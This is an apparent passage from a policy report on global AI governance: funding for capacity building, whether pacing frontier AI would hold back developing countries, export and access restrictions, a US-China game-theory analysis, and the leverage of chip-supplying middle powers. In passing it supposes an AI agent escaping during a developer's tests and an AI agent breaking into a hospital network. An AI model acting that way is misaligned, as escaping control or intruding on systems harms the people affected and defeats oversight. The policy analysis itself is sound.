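It also had no firm funding. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Call names no donors. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN already supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions. If they were funded to do so, these centres could start training testers long before a new fund had hired its staff.

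Three billion dollars would pay for a lot of AI testing but little computing. The four largest American AI companies spend about that much on infrastructure every two days, based on Kratsios's figure of nearly $700 billion. Divided equally among some 130 developing countries, the fund would give each about $23 million, enough for perhaps a few hundred advanced chips and the equipment around them, with nothing left for salaries or electricity. The same $23 million could pay a team of twenty testers for many years. A fund of this size would therefore do the most good by concentrating on people, local-language tests and shared machines.

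Donors may also be slow to pay. In 2009 rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year for climate measures by 2020. They reached that amount two years late, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Guterres compares the politics of AI with those of climate change. Companies might contribute to an AI fund sooner, because people trained to use AI become their customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread more quickly, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI services, so a fund that relied on such companies would have to ensure that the testers it funded were free to fail its donors' products.

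### Whether there is one Global South position

Nearly all developing countries object to receiving finished rules from abroad, and they want money and skills to help them meet whatever the rules require. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI, so many of their complaints about exclusion are accurate. A joint G77 statement represents its members reasonably well on these subjects.

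The G77 represents its members badly on whether anyone should slow down AI development. Pakistan would consider pacing it under certain conditions. South Africa and Kenya signed an appeal to keep frontier AI under human control, while Nigeria warns against paranoia and Argentina opposes regulation in advance. A common text can cover all these governments only if it avoids the question, as the Havana declaration's attack on monopolies does.

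Their circumstances differ as much as their opinions. The United Arab Emirates is also in the G77, and it sent a minister to Bridgetown to talk about its Falcon models, including one for the Emirati dialect, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports that Mottley, at the same meeting, called for investment in local infrastructure, diverse datasets and training so that countries could develop AI themselves. The Emirates already has most of what she asked for. A training limit might one day apply to Emirati or Indian companies, but it would affect Barbados only through the products it buys and any accidents the limit prevents.

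An agreement that offered shared test results, language data and an off-switch would give Barbados much of what it wants. DR Congo would also want money and a larger share of what its minerals earn. Neither offer would satisfy India unless the agreement allowed Indian companies to reach the frontier. Argentina would probably object to the liability rules that Barbados considers essential.

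## Would pacing hold developing countries back?

Pakistan's warning that pacing could become gatekeeping is fair for some kinds of limit and mistaken for others. A ceiling would stop developers in every country at the same level of AI capability. A freeze would hold each country at the level it had already reached. Access restrictions let development continue but control who may use a model, download its weights or buy the chips to run it. Governments have so far imposed only access restrictions, without any agreement on pacing.

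Developing countries could lose in two ways. The gap between them and the leaders could widen, or they could end up using worse AI than they otherwise would. A ceiling on frontier AI would probably narrow the gap, but it would also delay better AI for everyone.

Xinhua reports that Mottley asked at Bridgetown for all countries to be able to develop, test and use AI as they see fit. Few countries are close to building a frontier model, but people in every country use AI, so rules about use affect far more countries than rules about training.

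### Who would gain and who would lose

The open letter of 2023 called for a ceiling on AI capability by asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies with weaker models could have carried on until they caught up. The leading companies lose most from a rule like this, because they keep paying for data centres without a better model to sell. The companies that gain are those just behind them, which at present are mostly Chinese, though Indian or Emirati developers may join them one day.

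A ceiling would affect most countries only as customers. They would wait longer for better models, but more companies would offer the best ones allowed, and competition should lower prices.

A ceiling could still become gatekeeping if a few governments decided when to raise it, since they could wait until their own companies were ready. A ceiling also might not stop companies from buying chips. If the largest American companies kept spending nearly $700 billion a year, they would end a twelve-month halt with far more computing power than the rivals that had caught up with their models, and could quickly pull ahead again.

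A freeze would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins, so the division between countries would stay something like it was in 2025. That year, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

The United States, Britain and Japan tried a similar arrangement in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which fixed the total size of their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, roughly matching their existing strength. Many Japanese officers resented the lower figure, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. India, which wants every country to be free to develop its own models, would have similar reasons to resent a freeze on AI.

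A freeze is also hard to defend as a safety measure. Nigeria's open model for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba is far weaker than models that anyone can already rent or download, so forbidding its developers to improve it would protect nobody. Neither the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* nor the Nordic leaders asked for such a rule. But governments could impose a freeze by accident. If every new model needed a licence that cost tens of millions of dollars in tests, existing companies would pay, but newcomers would be unable to move beyond their current models. Setting the licensing threshold well above what newcomers are building would avoid this.

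Access restrictions favour countries that have their own frontier companies, and the allies those countries trust. All other countries lose, including some rich ones. The restrictions sometimes have a good safety reason. A model that finds flaws in banking software can help a criminal as well as a bank, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. But restricting customers does nothing about an agent that escapes during a company's own tests, and it lets the company keep improving the model.

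### If the leaders stopped for a year

Recent estimates suggest that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about as good as the best closed models were four months earlier. This lag is an average, and it has varied. Epoch AI put it at about a year in November 2024 and about three months in October 2025. The true lag may be longer than estimated, because developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests.

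Suppose the leading companies stop at today's level for twelve months, and nobody else may go past that level either. Open-weight developers keep improving at the leaders' former speed, reach the limit after four months, and then have to stop too. For the remaining eight months, anyone can download a model as capable as any in the world.

The followers might be slower than this, because they learn partly from the leaders, for example by training models on the answers of stronger ones. But the leaders' current models would stay on sale during the halt, so the followers could keep learning from them until they caught up. At half the leaders' former speed, they would reach the ceiling after eight months, and at a third, just as the halt ended. Even if the Chinese lag were six to twelve months, Amodei's longer estimate, most of them would catch up within the year.

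The table shows where each group would stand after twelve months. It measures ability in months of progress at the leaders' former speed, counted from today's frontier. A score of 8 means eight months better than today's best model, and a score of −4 means four months worse.

| Rule | Leaders' best model | Followers' best model | Best model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | 8 | 8 |
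| Ceiling at today's frontier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze of every developer | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Ceiling, with a ban on new open weights | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| No ceiling, with a ban on new open weights | 12 | 8 | −4 |

Under the ceiling, a clinic in Nairobi that runs an open-weight model catches up with the AI used by the richest hospital in California, but its model is still eight months behind where it would have been without the halt. People who care most about relative power, as many diplomats do, will see this as a gain for Kenya, while a doctor who wants a better tool will see it as a loss.

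Trouble could also arise when open-weight developers reach the ceiling. If the leaders stopped because their models had become dangerous, then four months later anyone could download a model with the same dangerous abilities and remove its safeguards. Governments would be under great pressure to ban its release. A ceiling that is fair to followers therefore spreads the abilities that may have justified it, unless a separate, lower limit applies to publishing weights.

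If governments banned all new open weights on the first day, the followers could still train up to the ceiling and sell access through their own servers. The Nairobi clinic could subscribe to one of those services and have a model as good as anyone's, but the supplier or the supplier's government could cut it off. The clinic's own downloaded copy would stay at today's open-weight level, four months behind the leaders during the halt and further behind every month once they started again.

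A ban without a ceiling would be much worse for the clinic, and nobody would slow down. After a year, the clinic's own copy would be sixteen months behind the leaders, compared with four months if there were no rules. This is close to what Pakistan fears.

A country without much compute gains little from the followers' success under any of these rules. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more, and a trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so a ministry in Kinshasa would need at least eight of them to run such a model. A server like that costs several hundred thousand dollars and needs reliable power and cooling. The ministry would probably rent time on machines abroad both before and after the halt. A ban on open weights would leave it with fewer companies to rent from, but it could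 not have afforded to run the largest models itself even without the ban.

Smaller models suit such a country better, and many of them run on an ordinary laptop. A long halt would eventually slow progress in small models too, because developers often train them on the output of large ones. That would take a while, though, since developers can still improve small models a good deal using today's large ones.

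### Restrictions that already exist

The National reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. President Trump had ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using them on national security grounds. It cut off Americans as well, presumably because it had no quick way to check every customer's nationality.

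The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees who worked on the models, according to European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026). It was based on a rule in American export law that treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export. The Forum complained that officials had not published the order or the reasons for it, or said how long it would last. By September, Anthropic was putting new models on sale again.

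The suspected problem was a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other companies' public models had similar flaws. If Anthropic was right, the order did little for safety. Even if it was wrong, nationality is a poor test of who is dangerous, because an American criminal would have passed it and a security engineer at a Kenyan bank would have failed.

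The Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies and researchers, used the episode to ask for three times as much public money for European models. It has an obvious interest in making dependence on America look frightening. But it is hard to dispute its main point, that one administrative order had cut European authorities, companies and research institutions off from the models without warning or any right of appeal. Hospitals and banks that rely on American AI could lose it in the same way. Governments in poorer countries have less influence in Washington than the Europeans, and fewer alternatives.

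European leaders raised the matter at the G7 summit in Évian a few days later. The governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China. In a joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Diplomats described the talks on sharing models as "delicate and evolving", The National reports.

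The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that the potential of these technologies should be available to all countries. A trusted partners scheme would share it more narrowly. India attended as a guest and might have some hope of joining, but most developing countries did not attend. A bank in Lagos may face the same attackers as a bank in Frankfurt, and if the Frankfurt bank gets better defences, attackers have more reason to target the one in Lagos. The G7 could address this by publishing the conditions for joining, such as secure storage and named users, and admitting any institution that met them.

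Chip controls are older, dating from October 2022, when the United States began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to more than forty other countries, partly to stop Chinese companies from buying through them. The list included Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo but not Kenya or Nigeria. In May 2025 Trump dropped the previous administration's diffusion framework, which would have capped sales to most of the world, but he left the earlier rules in place.

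Trump later relaxed the rules for China itself. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the H200 there if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case. Nvidia still could not sell its newest chips there. A Chinese company with billions of dollars could therefore seek to buy a chip one generation old, while most African universities could not afford one.

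The controls on China support pacing because they make it harder for a rival to overtake American companies if those companies slow down. That argument is hard to make for controls on DR Congo. A government that wanted to answer the charge of gatekeeping could start by promising quick approval for small orders, such as a few hundred chips for a public university, far too few to train a frontier model.

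### Building AI without a frontier model

The UN's scientific panel argued in its second thematic brief, published just before the Bridgetown summit, that many countries can get most of what they need without frontier models. If so, gatekeeping at the frontier would matter less. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) describes three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. The panel recommends starting with the problem and choosing the technology to fit it.

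A team in Dakar that wants a system to answer farmers' questions in Wolof can download an open model, collect good examples of the language, rent chips for a few weeks and train the model further. The panel considers this a workable way to get a language model at modest cost. It also thinks data is the best investment, because the same recordings and texts can improve many different systems. The Dakar team, for example, could reuse its collection when a better model came out. Yet data currently attracts the least money.

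The evidence is strongest for specific tasks. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that AI applications in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits, whereas the panel considers the effect of frontier models on whole economies still uncertain. This supports the view that a ceiling would leave much of today's useful AI unaffected, but it does not rule out large gains for developing countries from future frontier models.

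Other figures suggest that the main obstacles are more basic. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that about two billion people, roughly a quarter of the world, were offline in 2026. In the global North, 28.8% of working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter, compared with 16.2% in the South. Even the best frontier model would not help a farmer with no internet connection, and a year's halt would do that farmer very little harm. Morocco shows what a middle-income country can do without training its own frontier model. Its government and the French company Mistral have announced tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija.

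These routes depend on other people's decisions. Countries can adapt open models only if companies keep publishing them, and most of the best open models now come from China. As the strongest models become more valuable, more developers may follow Alibaba in keeping theirs closed. Countries that rent chips abroad can lose access if the host country changes its rules. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that spreading existing systems makes countries more dependent on the big technology companies. He is right about finished services that a ministry cannot inspect or move. A ministry with a downloaded model and a local collection of data is less dependent, because it can keep both when it changes supplier.

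Some middle powers might reduce their dependence by building frontier models together, as the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes, but few of the poorest countries could contribute much to such a project.

The panel also says that countries can avoid many of AI's risks by concentrating on narrower systems, which is true of risks from a government's own use of AI. A health service that runs a small, well-tested program for reading X-rays is less likely to be surprised by it than by a general-purpose agent. But the health service cannot avoid attacks by agents that others run, and those attacks were the main reason for proposing a limit.

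### What a delay would cost

The strongest argument that pacing would hold poorer countries back is that they need growth and better health care most urgently. The hope of a century's progress in a decade in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) rests on wider access to expertise, since skilled people are scarce in many developing countries and AI can supply some of their knowledge. A nurse without a specialist nearby might gain more from a good diagnostic system than a doctor in a large city hospital would.

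Frontier products can also reach these countries quickly. The Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20. Middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. If a new model spreads that fast, a halt to frontier development will soon affect people in developing countries too.

But the Bank does not think developing countries need frontier models of their own. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said they can benefit without large models or big data centres, according to Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era*. The Bank advises countries to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them to local conditions, and try to advance the technology only later. It expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits. Its examples include more diabetes screening in Bangladesh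 and weather forecasts that cut Indian farmers' costs. Most of the gains it already sees in public services come from predictive AI, which estimates things such as tomorrow's rain or a patient's risk of disease. A ceiling on the most capable general-purpose models would not restrict such systems.

The Bank warns that growth will come slowly to countries that lack electricity, connectivity and skills. It also says AI could widen the gaps between countries, whether or not anyone slows frontier AI development. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, similarly said at the UN in September that AI could widen access to knowledge if governed well, but could displace workers and expose critical systems if governed poorly, The Straits Times reports.

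The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years. If that gain arrived in equal yearly steps and a twelve-month halt delayed all of it by a year, the region's output would be about 0.4% lower in each of those ten years than without the halt. The region's economy is worth roughly $2 trillion a year, so it would lose about $8 billion a year, or $80 billion over the decade. That is a lot of money for a poor region, and many times the $3 billion that the UN hopes to raise for AI capacity.

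The true cost would probably be much lower, because the calculation assumes that the whole gain depends on models not yet built. Much of the gain could come from connecting more people to existing AI. If a quarter of it needed new frontier models, the halt would cost the region about $20 billion. The estimate also leaves out any damage the halt prevented. A serious AI accident that shut down payment systems across the region for weeks could easily cost a similar amount, but nobody knows how likely such an accident is or how much a halt would reduce the chance.

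Growth figures also leave out most of what people gain from better medicine. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa. If a frontier model would have led to a far better vaccine, a year's delay could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths. This is a serious objection to pacing even though trials and distribution take years anyway, because starting them a year later usually delays the vaccine by a year.

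Some of that loss is avoidable. Governments could exempt specialised scientific systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, as long as those systems did not help people design weapons. Researchers could also keep using every general-purpose model below the ceiling. But if the decisive discovery needed a more capable general model, patients would have to wait. How long a wait is justified depends on the danger, as it does for patients in rich countries, but poorer patients would have had less influence over the decision.

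### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known attempt to combine restraint with access. Most members promise to do without nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires members able to help to cooperate in spreading it, with due consideration for developing countries. Article VI also requires members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

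The bargain has achieved a lot. Nearly every country has joined, and only about nine have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped poorer members treat cancer with radiotherapy, improve crops and control insect pests, through programmes that few of them could have built alone.

Many members complain that the nuclear powers have done a poor job of keeping their side of the bargain. Those countries have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but they are still modernising the ones they have, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

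The promise of peaceful access has also been kept unevenly. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly with Canadian technology supplied for peaceful use, a group of exporting countries began, with good reason, to coordinate tighter controls. But in 2008, at the urging of the United States, the same group exempted India from an important restriction, although India had never joined the treaty. Countries that had signed it and accepted inspections could reasonably question what they had gained from their restraint.

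The agency pays for its inspections mainly from compulsory dues, while its main fund for technical help relies on voluntary contributions. Governments that are short of money can therefore cut the help more easily than the inspections.

A ceiling on AI would start out fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The treaty let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. A ceiling would restrict the leaders first and apply the same limit to anyone who reached it. Developing countries would give up the chance to go past the ceiling, which hardly any of them could do soon. The leaders would give up profits and perhaps part of their lead, so they would want firm promises that nobody would overtake them.

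In return for those promises, developing countries could ask for three things that the nuclear treaty left vague. Any model that has passed the agreed tests should be on sale to customers in every member country, whatever their nationality. Compulsory dues should fund help with testing and shared computing. The conditions for raising the ceiling should be public from the start, with a date for reviewing them, so that a temporary limit does not quietly become permanent.

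The promise to sell would be the hardest to get. Governments might still need to block a particular customer or suspend a model that turned out to be dangerous. The agreement could allow both if it required them to give reasons and to apply any suspension to their own citizens too. Even so, the United States would have to give up some of the freedom it used in June 2026, when it cut off foreigners without publishing an explanation. China would have to make a matching promise about its models and exports, or customers who turned to it would only be exchanging one government's control over their access for another's.

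## Which states must agree for a limit to hold?

No limit on frontier training can work without the United States and China, because nearly all the developers it would restrict are there. It is harder to say whether other countries must agree too. A treaty between the two would be the simplest to write, but the chips come from several other countries, and a company can rent computing power almost anywhere that has enough electricity. Any fixed level of AI also becomes cheaper to reach every year, so countries that could not break a limit today may be able to later.

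### The case for a treaty of two

Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that the United States led in AI and China came second, and he suggested that nobody else was close (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He is right about compute, since the two countries have about nine-tenths of the world's total. A treaty between them could also reach beyond their territory, because Washington could apply a training limit to every company based in the United States, wherever its data centres are, and Beijing could do the same with Chinese companies. It would leave out a few developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but none of them leads the field.

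A treaty between two states would also need fewer compromises, because every extra member brings its own industry and objections. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took about ten days in Moscow to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. But having few parties was not enough by itself, since the same three countries had spent the previous five years deadlocked over inspection. They succeeded only when they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

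The two powers could hold back newcomers without their consent. American export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the United States can already deny most countries the hardware for a frontier training run. Pakistan would rightly call this gatekeeping, but it might hold newcomers back for a while.

All of this assumes that the United States and China both want a limit. A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, shows why they might not.

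### Why both might race anyway

Suppose two governments must each choose whether to race or pace, without knowing what the other will do. Points stand for whatever a government values, such as growth and security. If both pace, each gets 6 points. If only one races, it gets 10 for its lead and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5, because neither gains much of a lead and hurrying harms both.

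Racing also risks a catastrophe that would take 100 points from each country, whoever caused it. Suppose the risk is 2% if one country races and 3% if both do. The average loss is then 2 or 3 points, which comes off both countries' scores. The table lists the American score first.

| Risk of 2% or 3% | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

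If China paces, the United States gets 8 points by racing and 6 by pacing. If China races, the United States gets 2 points by racing and none by pacing. Racing is two points better whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although each would have got 6 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a government that believed the other's promise would still gain by breaking its own.

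Now suppose that both governments think the risk is 6% with one racer and 8% with two, and leave everything else the same.

| Risk of 6% or 8% | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, −4 | −3, −3 |

If China paces, the United States now does better by pacing too, scoring 6 points instead of 4. If China races, the United States does slightly better by racing, scoring −3 instead of −4. Each government wants to do whatever the other does. This is an assurance game, in which each side mainly needs confidence that the other will pace. If the United States thinks China will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 10*p* − 4 on average and racing is worth 7*p* − 3. Pacing is therefore better when *p* is above one-third, whereas in the first game no value of *p* would make it better.

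The scores are invented, but they illustrate how the decision to race depends on the risk. If the risk from a single racer is above 4%, racing against a country that paces is not worthwhile, because the lead is worth only 4 points more than a shared pause. If a second racer would add more than 3 percentage points to the risk, a government should slow down even if its rival does not.

For a limit to hold, both governments have to see the danger, because one sceptical government is enough to keep both racing. If China believed the higher figures and the United States the lower ones, the United States would race whatever China did. China would expect this and race as well, because −3 is better than −4.

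A prisoner's dilemma can also have a better outcome if the players meet repeatedly. A country that cheats gains 2 points once, but it may then get 2 points instead of 6 in every later round. That possible loss can deter cheating only if there are later rounds. When Trump says "whoever wins SI wins", he describes a game that the two countries play once.

### What each government says about the risk

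Most of Trump's statements fit the first table. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he has called warnings of catastrophe from AI a "hoax". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he described the technology as "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November. A day later he sounded less sure, saying that super intelligence "may be too super".

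His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, does call Chinese models dangerous, and he argues that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the threat is an attack with the other side's models, the greater this threat seems, the worse it is to fall behind and the stronger the case for racing, so it does not produce an assurance game. Taking a danger more seriously weakens the case for racing only if either country's laboratories could bring that danger on both countries, for example by losing control of an AI system.

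Xi's language is closer to the second table. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development* reports that he said in Washington in September that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another" and not a contest that one side must lose. He also repeatedly mentions human control. But a government that privately wanted to race would have good reason to talk this way, since it would gain if its rival slowed down. Neither government has published an estimate of the risk. China is working hard to build its own advanced chips, but it would want them in either game.

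### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The firmest agreement dates from November 2024, when Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House said both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that an official Chinese summary included the same point. The promise was easy to make because neither country had said it wanted AI to make that decision, but it showed that the two could agree on a limit while competing in almost everything else.

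The next agreement came after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of super intelligence and a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's account of the visit also confirms that the two governments are talking. In it, Xi said they could continue an AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Officials had already held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the September talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

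The Americans proposed the channel for incidents that threaten national security, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could decide the incident was too small to report.

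Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on several subjects, including super intelligence. China's account mentions no limit on AI development and no agreement on military AI.

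American officials claimed much more when they got home. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If Beijing confirmed this, the Lima promise would extend well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation, and whether an officer who approves a computer's target list in a few seconds is really involved.

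KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. In a television interview, Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". A cap on training would probably not meet that condition. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI.

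Neither government has said that the presidents discussed pacing at any of these meetings. The presidents may have raised it privately, but Trump wrote before the September talks that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. The closest item on the official agenda is an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent promised this exchange in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help with a later limit, because the two countries could not enforce a capability threshold that they measured differently.

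The competition over chips got worse in the same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. A week later the Chinese foreign ministry referred to its earlier complaint of "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping even the H200 to China, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s.

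The two leaders will have another chance at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). According to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*, the main subjects will be deregulation, energy security and new technologies, Russia's president will not attend, and Washington did not invite South Africa. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. By early December neither government had announced an AI limit for the meeting, so the most likely result is another private conversation between the presidents.

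### The other countries a limit would need

Even if the two powers agreed, other countries would still matter, because the two do not make all their own chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors for these machines. TSMC uses ASML's machines in Taiwan to make most of Nvidia's best processors. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking.

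These countries could support a limit by sharing their companies' sales records, which would help inspectors work out how many advanced chips exist and who bought them. Without those records, each power would have to trust the other's count of its own chips. The supplier countries could also stop selling to a country that broke the agreement, which would prevent it from expanding its computing capacity for years.

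Data centres create a different problem, because under a training limit a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia for a run that it could not hide at home. The Malaysian government would have to let someone check the data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the November rules require licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Commerce Department evidently thinks that Chinese companies can rent significant computing power in such countries.

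American companies could try the same thing, since the new rules exempt companies with headquarters in the United States. Trump has also said he won't let American companies build data centres abroad. If he stopped them, a limit would depend less on other countries' cooperation, but those countries would lose the investment.

A deal between two powers may also offend the countries it leaves out. Trump called his meeting with Xi in October 2025 a summit of the "G2". In TRT World's *Trump describes meeting with Xi as ‘G2’*, the Chinese commentator Jianlu Bi objects that all countries should take part in world affairs and that two should not dominate. That is also China's official position, so Beijing would find it awkward to announce a treaty it had settled privately with Washington. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, suggested in October that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable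 rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Other governments could reasonably ask why two countries should draft rules for all of them.

Legitimacy helps with enforcement. The two powers might be able to force Malaysia to accept inspectors by threatening to withhold chips, but Malaysian officials who resented the arrangement could be slow to give inspectors access or report suspicious customers.

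### How long two could hold the line

The best reason to include more countries is probably that some of them could enter the field later. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a proposal by Bengio and 28 co-authors for middle powers to build frontier models together, projects that the most expensive training run of 2026 will cost about $1.1 billion. Few countries outside the two powers could pay for such runs regularly. But *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

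Suppose the two powers set a ceiling at what a $1.1 billion training run can achieve today. If methods kept improving at that rate, anyone could reach the ceiling for about $50 million after three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Progress might well slow once the leading companies had less reason to look for savings, but at half the speed the cost would still fall to about $230 million after three years. Dozens of governments and many companies could afford that, and passing the ceiling would cost only a little more.

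A single newcomer could undo the agreement. It would leave the United States and China each roughly in the position of the country that paces alone, which scores −4 points in the second table, and both would have a reason to start racing again.

The two powers could maintain a one-year pause by themselves, but a five-year limit would need the consent of countries that cannot yet build a frontier model. That consent would be easier to get before those countries are able to build one.

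### What middle powers could withhold

The supplier countries could, in principle, use their position to push the two powers towards a limit. Any penalty they imposed for racing would have to outweigh only the advantage of racing over pacing, which is much less than the whole value of AI. In the first table, that advantage is 2 points. If other countries could impose a penalty of 3 points on any country that raced, racing alone would bring 5 points instead of 8, less than the 6 from pacing together. Racing against another racer would bring −1, less than the 0 from pacing alone. Both powers would then do better to pace.

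Withholding chips is the strongest form of pressure, but it would be hard to use against the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. ASML's machines depend on a light source made in California, so the US government could retaliate by stopping ASML's production. A refusal to sell would also work slowly, since companies could keep running existing data centres and start large training runs on the chips they already had.

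The suppliers have already used most of their leverage against China. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there. The government could offer to relax some restrictions if China accepted a limit, but it would need American agreement. This leverage may also weaken with time. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

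The other source of leverage is access to markets. As with France's Paris Call, companies may leave and Washington may impose tariffs. A group of countries could still borrow from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which made staying outside expensive by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. An AI agreement could similarly admit only models from countries that kept the limit. Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia would together be a large enough market for exclusion to matter to developers.

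Even so, these countries probably would not punish the United States together, or for long. Doing so would cut off their own hospitals and businesses from the best tools, and each government would be tempted to make a separate deal. The same pressure would work much better in support of a treaty that both powers had already signed. Stopping chip sales to a country that broke its promise would be easier to defend at home than trying to force a country to make one.

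### A frontier model of their own

The November 2025 blueprint from Oxford and many other institutions would give middle powers a different kind of influence. It calls them "bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial AI skills and resources but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. If they trained a frontier model together, neither Washington nor Beijing could cut them off from advanced AI, and they would have more bargaining power.

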